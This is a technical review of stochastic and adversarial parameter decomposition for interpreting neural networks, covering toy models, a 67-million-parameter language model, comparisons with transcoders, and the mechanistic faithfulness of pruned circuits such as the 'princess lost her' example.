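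In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues reported that negative masks had made training unstable, and concluded in a post about the new work that "negative causal importances are a bad idea". They now set negative outputs to exactly 0 when calculating the mask, but use a slight slope when calculating the gradient. This gradient can only raise the predictor's output, so the output can recover but can't keep drifting downwards. With this change, most of the false splitting disappeared.

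The correction also strengthens the case for a single output mechanism in the dispute over the output matrix. Under a strong penalty, the old version of SPD had produced about 100 output pieces, much like APD. This split mostly goes away without negative masks, so it was largely a fault in the scoring, rather than a sign that both descriptions are valid and the penalty determines which one SPD finds.

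### Mechanisms that span several layers

Both methods can describe a mechanism that uses more than one layer. Braun and colleagues split the 50 neurons of the 100-function network between two MLP layers, so that it computed each function partly in each layer. APD found components that covered both layers, but more of them combined two functions than in the one-layer network. APD had trouble with networks of more than two layers.

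SPD succeeded on both this network and a three-layer one with 51 neurons and 102 functions. In each case, the subcomponents of the input matrices fell into one group per function, and all the output matrices together formed a single component. SPD started with 400 and 500 subcomponents, many more than it needed, so finding 100 and 102 groups is stronger evidence than the one-layer result. The results varied with the random starting values. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents made the neurons' contributions slightly too large, and Bushnaq and colleagues couldn't explain why.

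SPD produces subcomponents that each belong to a single matrix and doesn't group them, so Bushnaq and colleagues grouped them by hand. This was easy because they knew which functions the network computes. In a network with unknown mechanisms, they would need a separate procedure to decide which subcomponents belong together.

The predictors could also be a problem in deeper networks. Each one receives only the number that its own subcomponent reads, and nothing from later layers. If a later layer always cancels a subcomponent's contribution on certain inputs, the predictor can score the subcomponent correctly only if that number happens to distinguish those inputs from the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues suggested giving the predictors information from the whole network.

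## Scoring pieces of the weights in a 67-million-parameter language model

Each predictor in SPD receives only the number that its own subcomponent reads. That was enough for toy networks, but in a language model the same word can matter in one place and not in another. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". A subcomponent that reads the same number at both occurrences of "bank" gets the same causal importance at both, although the second "bank" probably matters more for predicting what follows "manager". They therefore put a small attention head in front of the predictors, so that each score also depends on the word's position and the rest of the text.

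### Scores for each position in a text

Christensen and Smith first tried this on a transformer with two layers, one attention head in each and no MLPs. Its input is a random sequence in which a special token S appears twice, the second time at the end, and it has to output the token M that followed the first S. In the first layer, M's position can attend to the S before it and record that it follows an S. In the second layer, the final S can then attend to M and copy it.

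The table gives the average number of subcomponents with an importance above zero at each position.

| Matrix | First S | M | Final S | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, query | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| First layer, key | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.183 |
| First layer, value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second layer, query | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second layer, key | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second layer, value | 0 | 5.053 | 0 | 0 |

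This is almost exactly the two-step circuit. The last row needs more than one subcomponent because the copied information has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. But the decomposed model's attention pattern in the first layer differed noticeably from the original's. Training compared only the output at the final token, so attention could probably change at positions that don't affect that output.

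They then decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Only 96 subcomponents were active. Two in the first MLP layer were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name, and one only on "Woods". Removing the directions of one athlete's subcomponents from the original weights made the model much less likely to name that athlete's sport and hardly affected the other sentence. After the Woods edit, the model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had removed the link from Woods to golf but not from golf to Woods.

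Processing two sentences uses very little of a model, so training can use the many spare subcomponents to build a computation that the original model doesn't perform. Christensen and Smith reduced this risk by masking a random subset of the layers at a time, so that no subcomponent could depend on the others being decomposed. The edits to the original weights are better evidence, but they cover only a few facts.

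### Five losses for a whole language model

Bushnaq and colleagues went on to decompose a whole language model, the one with 67 million weights, using adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). They split 24 matrices, six in each of the four layers: the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention heads and the two matrices of the MLP. These contain about 28 million weights. The rest of the model is the table that converts tokens to and from lists of numbers, which they left whole. They provided 38,912 subcomponents and trained them to minimise

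loss = 0.5 × adversarial error + 0.5 × random error + 0.0002 × importance penalty + 0.0001 × frequency penalty + 10,000,000 × remainder penalty

The random error, which comes from SPD, is the KL divergence between the original output and the output under random masks. SPD masked either every matrix or one at a time, while VPD masks a random selection of the 24 matrices, which covers more kinds of damage for the same amount of computation. The adversarial error is the same divergence, but an optimiser chooses the masks to make it as large as possible.

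The importance penalty again adds up the scores, each raised to a power p, but p now falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. High powers make training easier, and low ones bring the penalty closer to a count of the subcomponents that are on. By the end of training p is below 1, so VPD's penalty favours giving all the importance to one of two redundant parts and none to the other.

The new frequency penalty favors splitting subcomponents that seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the number they read was positive and another when it was negative. Such a split doesn't reduce the importance penalty, because one half is important whenever the whole was. The frequency penalty multiplies a subcomponent's total importance s over a batch by log₂(1 + s). If the original is important at 512 positions, its penalty is 512 × log₂ 513, or about 4,609. Two halves that are each important at 256 of those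 positions have a combined penalty of about 4,099.

The remainder is what is left of a matrix after subtracting all its subcomponents. Its importance is always 0, so both kinds of mask can remove any fraction of it. The last penalty keeps the remainder small. That penalty's multiplier is huge only because the average squared remainder is tiny, about 0.0000024 per weight by the end of training.

### A scoring network larger than the model

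VPD replaces SPD's separate predictors with one transformer that scores all 38,912 subcomponents at every position. Its input is the list of activations entering each of the 24 matrices, 27,648 numbers per position. It reduces these to 2,048, passes them through eight layers with an MLP width of 8,192, and outputs one score per subcomponent. Its size follows from these dimensions, leaving out a few small terms:

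| Part of the scoring network | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input projection | 27,648 × 2,048 | 56.6 million |
| Attention, eight layers | 8 × 4 × 2,048² | 134.2 million |
| MLPs, eight layers | 8 × 2 × 2,048 × 8,192 | 268.4 million |
| Output projection | 2,048 × 38,912 | 79.7 million |
| Total | | 539 million |

The scoring network's eight layers alone have about 403 million weights, six times as many as the language model. The full scoring network has eight times as many weights as the language model and 19 times as many as the 28 million it scores.

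A network this large could easily compute the next token itself and then switch on whichever subcomponents happen to produce it. The masks are meant to prevent this by letting a subcomponent with a score of 0 be present at any strength, so a shortcut that depends on its absence will fail. Bushnaq and colleagues report that they could get almost perfect output by using the scores themselves as masks in training, but they don't train this way because such a result could come from this kind of shortcut.

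Unlike the language model, the scoring network also receives later words when it scores a position, because a word's contribution may matter only if it is used at a later position. Researchers can check a score by ablating the subcomponent, but they can't tell why the scoring network produced it, because that network is another transformer that nobody has interpreted.

Training the decomposition took 400,000 steps, each on 64 texts of 512 tokens, for a total of 13.1 billion positions. That is a quarter of the number used to train the language model, but each position required several passes through the model and one through the much larger scoring network. After training, scoring a new text takes one pass through the model and one through the scoring network.

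### Why random masks were not enough

Random masks test the average case. Suppose 100 subcomponents have an importance of 0 on some input, and half of them raise a logit by 0.1 each while the other half lower it by 0.1 each, so their contributions cancel. Independent random masks typically change the logit by about 0.3, a barely noticeable error. Deleting only the 50 that lower the logit raises it by 5, which multiplies the token's odds by about 150, but random sampling would practically never produce that combination.

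Training with random masks almost never tests what happens when all the unimportant subcomponents are deleted at once, even though that is the ordinary test of a decomposition. With 1,000 unimportant subcomponents, the average mask value nearly always falls between 0.47 and 0.53, far from 0. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second decomposition without the adversarial error, it did much worse than the main one when most of the unimportant subcomponents were missing. They also found that an optimiser could choose masks for decompositions trained this way that made the output worse than random.

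To find damaging masks, VPD calculates the gradient of the output error with respect to each mask, then moves every mask a little in the direction that increases the error, keeping it within its allowed range. Taking many of these steps at each training step would require too much computation, so VPD takes only three and carries the resulting masks over to the next batch. The masks become more damaging as training goes on. They could get stuck at values that do little harm, so the evaluation starts with new masks and takes many more steps.

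### How much of the model survives masking

The 9,972 subcomponents counted as live had an average importance that stayed above one millionth. An average position uses 205 of them, or between eight and nine per matrix, although each matrix can act in up to 768 independent directions. The second layer had 848 live subcomponents and used 19 per position, while the last layer had 3,472 and used 92.

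Bushnaq and colleagues then measured how well the model predicts text under different masks, without the remainder:

| What stays in the model | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every subcomponent, unmasked | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
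| Every subcomponent multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows how far through its training the original model was when it predicted text equally well. Progress is slow late in training, so a rise of only 0.01 in cross-entropy corresponds to losing 18% of the training compute. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above 0 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by only about a fifth, but this corresponds to losing nearly nine-tenths of the training compute.

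For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that recovered 10% of the compute when it replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4. VPD recovers about as much while masking every layer, but in a far smaller model. The measure also depends on how efficiently each model was trained.

The random masks do better than keeping only the important subcomponents. They leave about half of the "unimportant" material in place, so that material must still contribute something. Each unimportant subcomponent contributes too little to justify the penalty for keeping it, but the contributions of thousands of them add up. Raising the cut-off from 0 to 0.1 makes almost no difference, so subcomponents with very low scores do little.

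The results are much worse when an optimiser chooses the masks. This test used 128 texts of 512 tokens each:

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps the model still writes text that makes some sense. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of roughly 8, so after 160 steps the masked model is far worse than a uniform guess. It puts almost all its probability on tokens to which the original model gives very low probability. These masks can change only the parts of the weights that VPD scored as wholly or partly removable, so the decomposition falls well short of strict mechanistic faithfulness.

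### How much robustness to demand

An extreme example shows why such a requirement is needed. Suppose someone makes a separate component for each text in a dataset, choosing its weights so that the network gives the original output on that text. Each component gets an importance of 1 on its own text and 0 on all the others, and one last component makes the components sum to the original weights. Keeping only the important component reproduces the output perfectly on every text in the dataset. But the components are just a lookup table, which someone could build without examining the network's weights, and they would not help explain what the network does with a new text.

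Bushnaq and colleagues require mechanistic faithfulness, which rules out the lookup table because the components for other texts would interfere with the component for the current text whenever they were present.

The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one text and another set explains the output on a second text, the two sets together should still give the right output on both, because whatever the second set adds is unimportant for the first text, and vice versa. Researchers could then build up from explaining single predictions to explaining a behavior such as bracket closing, and eventually the whole model. Circuits that pass only the usual deletion test might give the wrong output when combined.

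This is a good argument for testing many combinations, but it doesn't establish that the output must survive the worst one, because random masks would already break the lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues also raise a reason not to insist on the worst case. A network in superposition can hold more circuits than it has neurons, and each idle circuit adds a little interference. If the 100 subcomponents from the earlier example belong to idle circuits, their pushes on the logit are noise that normally cancels. An unrestricted adversary can change the output by keeping the positive noise and deleting the negative, even though the network wasn't using any of these circuits. To pass the test, VPD would have to mark them all as important, and the description of a single prediction could become too long to be useful.

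As a compromise, they make the adversary use the same masks on every text in a batch. If the signs of the noise vary randomly between texts, masks that change a logit by 5 on one text will typically change it by only about 0.7 on another, in either direction, whereas a real fault in the decomposition would cause damage on many texts at once. Using shared masks is also closer to how someone might use the scores. To remove a model's knowledge of biology, for instance, they would delete one fixed set of subcomponents and want the model to behave normally on every other subject. During training, each place in the batch has its own masks, but the texts in that place keep changing, so the masks can't be tuned to any one text for long.

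The divergence of 40.2 comes from the restricted adversary, so noise on a single text can't explain it. But the adversary adjusts thousands of masks against only 128 texts, so it may have adapted to that batch. Applying the same masks to new texts would help show whether the divergence comes from this adaptation or from a fault in the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that VPD is less robust than they would like, and they expect a better optimiser than their "relatively primitive" one to improve it.

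Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest requiring it for the ablations that someone might realistically perform, on the inputs that person cares about. That standard is sensible for a researcher who wants to delete a few subcomponents, since 160 steps of coordinated damage will never happen by accident. It is less reassuring for combining explanations of thousands of texts, which is the main reason for requiring robustness. They say it is unclear whether the current decomposition is robust enough for that.

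The test may also be too strict because the adversary can remove one subcomponent of a mechanism without the others, which nobody would want to do. Grouping subcomponents before choosing the masks would avoid this. VPD groups them only after training, and only by whether they are important at the same positions, so it can't group a query and a key that work together from different positions.

### Active but not necessary

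A subcomponent can respond strongly to an input that doesn't need it. Bushnaq and colleagues measure the response separately from causal importance, as

subcomponent activation = length of U × (V · x)

where x is the incoming activation, V is the direction the subcomponent reads and U is the direction it writes. If it reads 4 and U is (0.5, −1), which has a length of 1.12, its activation is 4.5. This number depends only on what happens at that matrix. Whether the subcomponent is necessary also depends on what the rest of the network does with its output.

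The clearest case is a subcomponent of the second layer's query matrix, labelled 1.attn.q:308. It is strongly active on linking verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems", but it is usually important only when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", as in "it is unusual" or "there was a risk". In "she is" or "they were", it is typically just as active but has an importance of 0.

The explanation lies in how attention works. A query affects the output only by changing which earlier words the head attends to, and for that it needs a matching key. Each pair of query and key subcomponents adds this amount to the attention score:

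(number the query reads) × (match between what the two write) × (number the key reads)

Suppose the query subcomponent reads 6 at "is" and the match is 0.5. If the key subcomponent reads 4 at "it", the pair adds 6 × 0.5 × 4 = 12 to the score. If the earlier word is "she" instead and the key subcomponent reads 0 there, the pair adds nothing, so deleting the query subcomponent changes nothing.

Two key subcomponents match this query particularly well. The first, 1.attn.k:218, responds to "it", and the second, 1.attn.k:485, responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". The second tends to be important only when a linking verb comes later, so its score at "there" depends on a word the language model hasn't yet reached. The scoring network can use that word only because it receives the whole text.

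The resulting detector is crude because a verb late in a passage sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. When this happens, the query subcomponent can become important without helping to identify the grammar. The evidence for its role comes from selected example texts and the strength of the matches in the weights, which explain the pattern well but don't show how often it has exceptions.

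Listing every active subcomponent would therefore make a circuit look larger than it is. A gradient score would avoid this mistake, because a small change to the query has no effect without a matching key. But it would be less reliable when a matching key has already saturated the attention.

### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four MLP layers of the model with transcoders and measured the rise in cross-entropy. VPD gave a smaller rise than transcoders trained in the usual way on each layer's output, for the same number of active parts. This held whether they counted the parts per matrix, per MLP layer or by the number of weights involved.

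The comparison favours VPD, which trains on the model's final output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained new transcoders on the final output too. They did this in two ways, giving each transcoder either the original model's activations as input (clean inputs) or activations that already contained errors from the transcoders below it. They then tested each version under both conditions:

| Method | Rise in cross-entropy with clean inputs | Rise with errors passed on |
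|---|---|---|
| One transcoder per layer, trained on clean inputs | As low as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| One transcoder per layer, trained with errors passed on | 1.6–2.2 | As low as 0.32 |
| VPD, importance above 0 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD no longer outperforms the transcoders when they are tested under the conditions they were trained for. With 16 active features per layer, transcoders tested on clean inputs have a rise of about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But they do badly in the other condition. A transcoder trained with errors passed on learns to correct the mistakes of the transcoders below it, which the original MLP layer doesn't do. VPD's result hardly changes between conditions because its subcomponents are parts of the original layers. So the claim that VPD needs fewer parts depends on how the transcoders were trained, while the evidence that it imitates the layers more faithfully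 is stronger.

VPD also seems to avoid needless splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues provided from half to four times as many subcomponents as in the main run, the number of live ones stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. The number of live transcoder features, however, grew roughly in line with the number available.

Although the count is stable, the subcomponents that VPD finds vary between runs. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the training from different random starts and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions they read, 0.48 for the directions they write and 0.28 for the two combined. With the usual training, transcoders scored 0.81 and cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61. When trained on the final output instead, they scored 0.35–0.44, so part of the difference between VPD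 and transcoders comes from the training objective.

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, two runs could give different lists of necessary parts for the same prediction, and no experiment on that prediction could decide between them. A researcher can still test whether each list works, but should be cautious about calling one of them the mechanism.

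### Doubts about larger models

In the post announcing VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues describe parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". A reader objected that the method relies on each part mattering at only a few tokens, but that the circuits most worth understanding, such as any that produce deception, might be in use much of the time. One of the researchers replied that VPD can find parts that are almost always in use. For example, it represents attention to the previous few words with one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, which are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Deleting the query subcomponent greatly reduces attention to recent words in several heads at once. The researcher conceded that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if all of them were in use at every token.

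*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tests VPD on single matrices from three larger models and compares it with the paper's own method, ASPD. ASPD learns features of the activations and pieces of the weights together, and switches each piece on only when its feature is active. It trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass back through the later layers.

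In one of the tests, a language model sees four texts on which a piece is active and one on which it isn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing scores 0.20. Another test deletes the pieces that most affect a chosen feature and measures how far the damage is confined to that feature, as a ratio to the result of deleting random pieces. A ratio of 1 is no better than random.

| Model and matrix | Odd one out, VPD | Odd one out, ASPD | Deletion ratio, VPD | Deletion ratio, ASPD |
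|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, into the MLP | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, out of the MLP | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, VPD's pieces had no recognisable theme, and ignoring importance scores below 0.1 didn't help. In the 67-million-parameter model, the same cut-off had made VPD about as good as ordinary transcoders on a similar test. Also training VPD to match the matrix's own output improved its results on the odd-one-out test only slightly. Cao and colleagues also found that VPD's ablation losses had mixed effects on VPD and generally made a transcoder worse.

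These results come from the developers of a rival method, and poor settings could account for some of VPD's failure. VPD needs careful tuning for each new model, and Bushnaq and colleagues say the importance penalty and two learning rates usually take the most work. The tests also measure whether pieces have a clear theme and a local effect, and a piece can have both without being necessary for the model's output. ASPD drops the requirements that its pieces add up to the original weights and that the output survive arbitrary ablations, so nothing in its training rules out a version of the lookup table. Even so, near-chance scores on both larger models seriously weaken the claim that VPD is ready to scale. Until someone gets it to work on a model of that size, the evidence for its importance scores is limited to small networks and one small language model.

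## "The princess lost her crown": a circuit of six parts and one of 150

After "The princess lost", the 67-million-parameter model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To do this, it has to predict a pronoun after the verb and match it to "princess". Bushnaq and colleagues used pruning to find the subcomponents behind this prediction. They were left with 150 when they tested the circuit with adversarial ablation during pruning, and six when they pruned without that test.

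### Narrowing the scores to one word

VPD scores a subcomponent by its effect on the whole output distribution at every position, so even a simple prompt has hundreds of subcomponents with an importance above 0. Many of these have nothing to do with "her". Some may matter only for how likely "the" is after "lost", or for the full stop at the end.

To find the parts that matter for "her", Bushnaq and colleagues keep the subcomponents fixed and learn new importance scores for this prompt alone. Every subcomponent with an importance above 0 at some position gets an adjustable score there, which starts at the scoring network's value. Gradient descent then changes these scores over 2,000 steps. A score that starts at 0 stays at 0, so the circuit can contain only parts that VPD had already marked as important. For the larger circuit, they minimise

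loss = 0.5 × (−ln p₁) + 0.5 × (−ln p₂) + 0.09 × importance penalty

Here p₁ is the probability of "her" after "lost" under random masks, and p₂ is its probability under masks an adversary chooses to lower it. The importance penalty now raises each importance to the power 0.3. An importance of 0.1 therefore incurs about half the penalty of an importance of 1, so keeping a part at low strength is rarely worthwhile.

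The adversary takes four gradient steps each time. VPD usually reduces noise by sharing masks across texts, which isn't possible with a single prompt, so Bushnaq and colleagues instead let the adversary alter only the subcomponents that started with an importance above 0. The thousands of others, which are inactive according to VPD, get random masks.

For the smaller circuit, they drop both kinds of test. They multiply each subcomponent by its own score, measure the probability of "her" and minimise

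loss = −ln p + 1.0 × importance penalty

This only requires the circuit to work when everything else is gone.

### Scoring the edges

The new scores determine which parts belong to the circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues then score the edges between those parts to trace how information moves through it. For an edge from subcomponent s to subcomponent t, the score is

edge = gradient from s to t with other paths blocked × number s reads × importance of s

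The gradient measures how fast the number that t reads changes with the number that s reads. Blocking stops the backward pass at every other subcomponent, which leaves only the direct effect of s on t. A direct effect can skip layers because of the residual stream.

Suppose s has a direct gradient of 0.5 to t and also affects t through a third subcomponent, m. The gradient is 0.6 from s to m and 0.5 from m to t, so this route adds 0.3 and the ordinary gradient from s to t is 0.8. A fourth subcomponent, u, is strongly active but has an importance of 0. With these invented numbers, the edges are:

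| Edge | Gradient, other paths blocked | Number the source reads | Importance of the source | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s → t | 0.5 | 4 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| s → m | 0.6 | 4 | 0.9 | 2.16 |
| m → t | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1 | 1.2 |
| u → t | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary gradient would give the edge from s to t a score of 0.8 × 4 × 0.9 = 2.88, which includes the route through m even though m has its own edge to t. The edge from u gets a score of zero, although u contributes 5 to t's input.

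The feature graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku treat attention patterns as fixed, whereas these gradients pass through the attention calculation, so a key or query can have an edge too. But this brings back the usual gradient errors, including those from saturated attention. Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that the graph doesn't describe how one part's value depends on another's, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

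### Two routes to "her"

The largest positive edge into "her" comes from 3.attn.o:281, a subcomponent of the fourth layer's attention output matrix. Its largest inputs are a key and a value subcomponent at "princess". The key is important at almost every token and belongs to the model's general mechanism for attending to the previous word, so the model can attend to "princess" without recognising the word. The value subcomponent, 3.attn.v:676, carries the information that the princess is female. It gets this mainly from two subcomponents of the first MLP layer, one of which reads the "princess" embedding. The other responds to female names and text about women, but also to apparently unrelated text, some of it scientific. When Bushnaq and colleagues deleted 3.attn.o:281 from the original model, "his" became the most likely next word.

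The second-largest edge comes from 2.mlp.down:773, in the third layer's MLP. Its main input is 2.mlp.up:401, which is important mostly on words used as verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", it has an importance of 1 at the first "like" and 0 at the second. 2.mlp.up:401 gets input from several first-layer subcomponents that respond to "lost".

Bushnaq and colleagues interpret this second route as detecting a verb and making object pronouns more likely. The label doesn't fit perfectly, since "her" is possessive in this sentence and the route also appears when the answer is "his". It may make several kinds of pronoun more likely after a verb.

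The six-part circuit contains four parts of the first route and two of the second, nearly the same ones that have the strongest edges in the larger circuit. It has no key or query subcomponents, so when it runs alone, all the attention scores should be equal, and the heads should attend evenly to "The", "princess" and "lost" instead of mostly to the previous word, as they do in the full model. The information still gets through, and the circuit gets the right answer, because it keeps the value subcomponent only at "princess", so the heads have nothing to copy from the other two words.

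### One probability under three kinds of mask

The intact model's probability for "her" is 0.586. With everything outside the circuit masked, the probabilities are:

| Masks on the other parts | 150-part circuit | Six-part circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Scores used as masks | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial, four steps | 0.443 | Below 0.0005 |

The six-part circuit passes the first two tests easily but fails the third completely. Pruning with random masks alone gave a circuit of 14 parts, which also fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masks.

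A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose "her" has only one competitor, and its lead over that competitor in logits is a sum of separate contributions. One main part adds 2, ten supporters add 1 each and ten opponents subtract 1 each. In the intact model, the lead is 2, which gives "her" a probability of 0.88. The table shows the lead and the probability for two possible circuits.

| What happens to the other parts | Main part only | Main part and ten supporters |
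|---|---|---|
| All deleted | 2 (0.88) | 12 (1.000) |
| All halved, as random masks do on average | 2 (0.88) | 7 (0.999) |
| Worst combination | −8 (0.0003) | 2 (0.88) |

The main part seems to be enough by itself unless the adversary deletes the supporters and keeps the opponents, so a circuit that withstands this has to include the supporters. It can leave out the opponents, because the loss only requires "her" to be likely, and deleting them pushes its probability close to 1. The real results have much the same pattern, although the contributions in the real model won't simply add up.

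A probability of 0.443 under attack is better than it looks, because the adversary can choose to leave every part intact, which gives roughly the original model and its probability of about 0.586. A perfect adversary could therefore hold any circuit to about 0.586 or less, and the 150-part circuit reaches three-quarters of that. Bushnaq and colleagues take the shortfall as a sign that the circuit still misses some of the relevant computation. A longer attack might lower the 0.443 further.

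### A loss that favours certainty

When everything else is deleted, both circuits give "her" a higher probability than the full model does. This is expected, because the loss, −ln p, is lowest when p is 1. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an alternative loss, the KL divergence between the circuit's whole output distribution after "lost" and the model's, but they didn't use it for these circuits. The table shows how much the choice of loss matters. For simplicity, it treats all words other than "her" as a single alternative.

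| Probability of "her" | −ln p | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.443 (150 parts, adversarial masks) | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| 0.586 (intact model) | 0.53 | 0 |
| 0.895 (six parts alone) | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 1.000 (150 parts alone) | Almost 0 | At least 2.47 |

The 150-part circuit on its own is the best of the four by the loss they used, but it is the worst copy of the model by KL divergence, because it almost eliminates alternatives to which the model gives a combined probability of 0.414. Separating those alternatives could only raise the divergences, so the six-part circuit's true divergence may be well above 0.32.

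The 150-part circuit is not mechanistically faithful, because the probability of "her" varies from 0.443 to 1.000 depending on the masks. It guarantees only that "her" stays fairly likely under the attacks tested. A circuit that had to reproduce the model's uncertainty would also need the parts that favour other words, and could be larger.

The choice of loss also affects what the circuit explains. *Paper Summary*, from Goodfire, the company where most of VPD's developers work, describes the 150 parts as those required to predict "her" instead of "his". But the loss compares "her" with every word in the vocabulary, including "the" and "a". The verb route helps make a pronoun likely, so it might not be needed in a circuit that only had to choose between "her" and "his".

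The sizes of the two circuits aren't directly comparable either, because the penalty on the smaller one was 11 times as strong, though this probably explains little of the gap. With six parts, −ln p is already only 0.11, so adding more parts could reduce it by at most 0.11. At the weaker penalty of 0.09, only one more whole part would be worth keeping, or about seven if the penalty is an average over the prompt's six tokens. Ordinary masks should therefore give a small circuit at either penalty. The figure of 150 is less certain, since a stronger penalty would have removed more of the parts that protect "her" from the adversary.

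### A lady and a prince

The six-part circuit also works on "The lady lost her crown" when it runs alone. Keeping the same six subcomponents at the same positions, Bushnaq and colleagues again got a probability of 0.895 for "her". The circuit generalises much less well under random masks, when about half of everything else is present. The probability was then only 0.275, compared with 0.969 on the original prompt.

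They then repeated both kinds of pruning on "The prince lost his crown", where the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. Adversarial pruning, with a slightly weaker penalty than before, left 160 parts. This circuit gave "his" a probability of 1.000 on its own and 0.383 under attack. It shares 95 parts, at the same positions, with the 150-part circuit. The shared parts include the verb route but not the parts that carry the information that the princess is female.

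Ordinary masks again left six parts, none of which is in the six-part circuit for "princess". We would expect different parts for "prince", but the verb is the same in both sentences. For "lost", one circuit keeps two subcomponents in the third layer and the other keeps two in the first. The larger circuits contain both pairs, which are successive stages of the same route. Someone who had only the small circuits might wrongly conclude that the model handles "lost" differently in the two sentences, when pruning had just kept different stages of that route. This risk is a better argument for the adversarial test than the difference in size.

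The four parts that carry information from "prince" respond in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to "his" unless something indicates a woman. As support, they ran the princess prompt with only the six prince parts, and the model predicted "his". That is weak evidence, because they had selected those parts for producing "his". The earlier deletion of 3.attn.o:281 from the otherwise intact model is more convincing, because it also gave "his" and nobody had optimised the model for that answer.

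### How far the criticism reaches

Bushnaq and colleagues believe that circuits found with ordinary masks are mechanistically unfaithful and that this problem affects much of the research on finding circuits. They cite two 2021 methods that learn masks and then ablate with them. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues also treat the search as an optimisation problem and solve it with gradient-based pruning, so the same objection would apply to their method.

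The usual tests might not reveal the fault. Arora and colleagues check their neuron circuits by setting everything outside the circuit to its mean, and then by ablating the circuit itself. The six-part circuit could well pass tests like these, because it predicts "her" when everything else is removed, and deleting just one of its parts makes the model prefer "his".

Work on a different kind of model provides independent evidence of the problem. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which most weights are zero and pruned them to small circuits for narrow tasks. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, largely replicated this with two-layer models, then tried the same pruning on a nonsense task. After "when rita went to the woods," the circuit had to produce "when", and after the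 same words about Leo it had to produce "is". The model had no reason to learn this behaviour, yet a circuit of about 30 nodes was sufficient for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for the correct pronouns, "she" and "he".

Drori also compared what the parts did before and after pruning. In one pronoun circuit, a head that normally attends strongly to the name attended equally to every word after pruning, as the six-part circuit should. In another, a node that was positive on male names before pruning was negative on female names afterward.

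The pruned circuits could also follow the wrong rule. Given a sentence such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", a circuit can choose the pronoun that matches the gender of the first name or the one opposite to the gender of the second. Drori pruned only on sentences with one male and one female name, where both rules give the same pronoun. Of 100 runs, 77 reached a low enough loss, but many of the resulting circuits used only the second rule. On sentences with two names of the same gender, those circuits gave the wrong pronoun, while the original model gave the right one an average probability of 0.81.

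Some of these failures may have arisen because Drori replaced pruned activations with zeros. Gao and colleagues used means, and Drori concedes that this might have given more faithful circuits, though the one for the pronoun task would have had about 100 nodes. Layer normalisation also helped unfaithful circuits perform well, by scaling up the few contributions that survived pruning. Fixing the scaling factors at their original values made the circuits much larger, and improved generalisation in one model but worsened it in another.

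There is still a good case for the six-part circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* defines a circuit as a sparse subset that recovers much of the model's performance under a stated intervention. Li and Janson also look for sufficient subsets, and their optimal constants do as little damage as possible, which is the opposite of what an adversary would do. By these definitions the six parts are a good circuit for "her", and Bushnaq and colleagues agree that they are sufficient. But it doesn't follow that everything outside the circuit is unimportant. Drori's nonsense task shows how little sufficiency can establish when an optimiser chooses what to delete.

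The criticism also applies more strongly to some methods than to others. An optimiser that adjusts all the masks together can find deletions whose effects happen to cancel, but a method that ranks parts by separate scores is less able to. For a similar reason, Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than the pruned circuits, but hasn't tested this. In a comment on Drori's post, a parameter decomposition researcher suspected that recent neuron circuits have the same problem, but hadn't checked either. Bushnaq and colleagues base their wider claim on circuits from one small model and extend it to earlier methods by argument.

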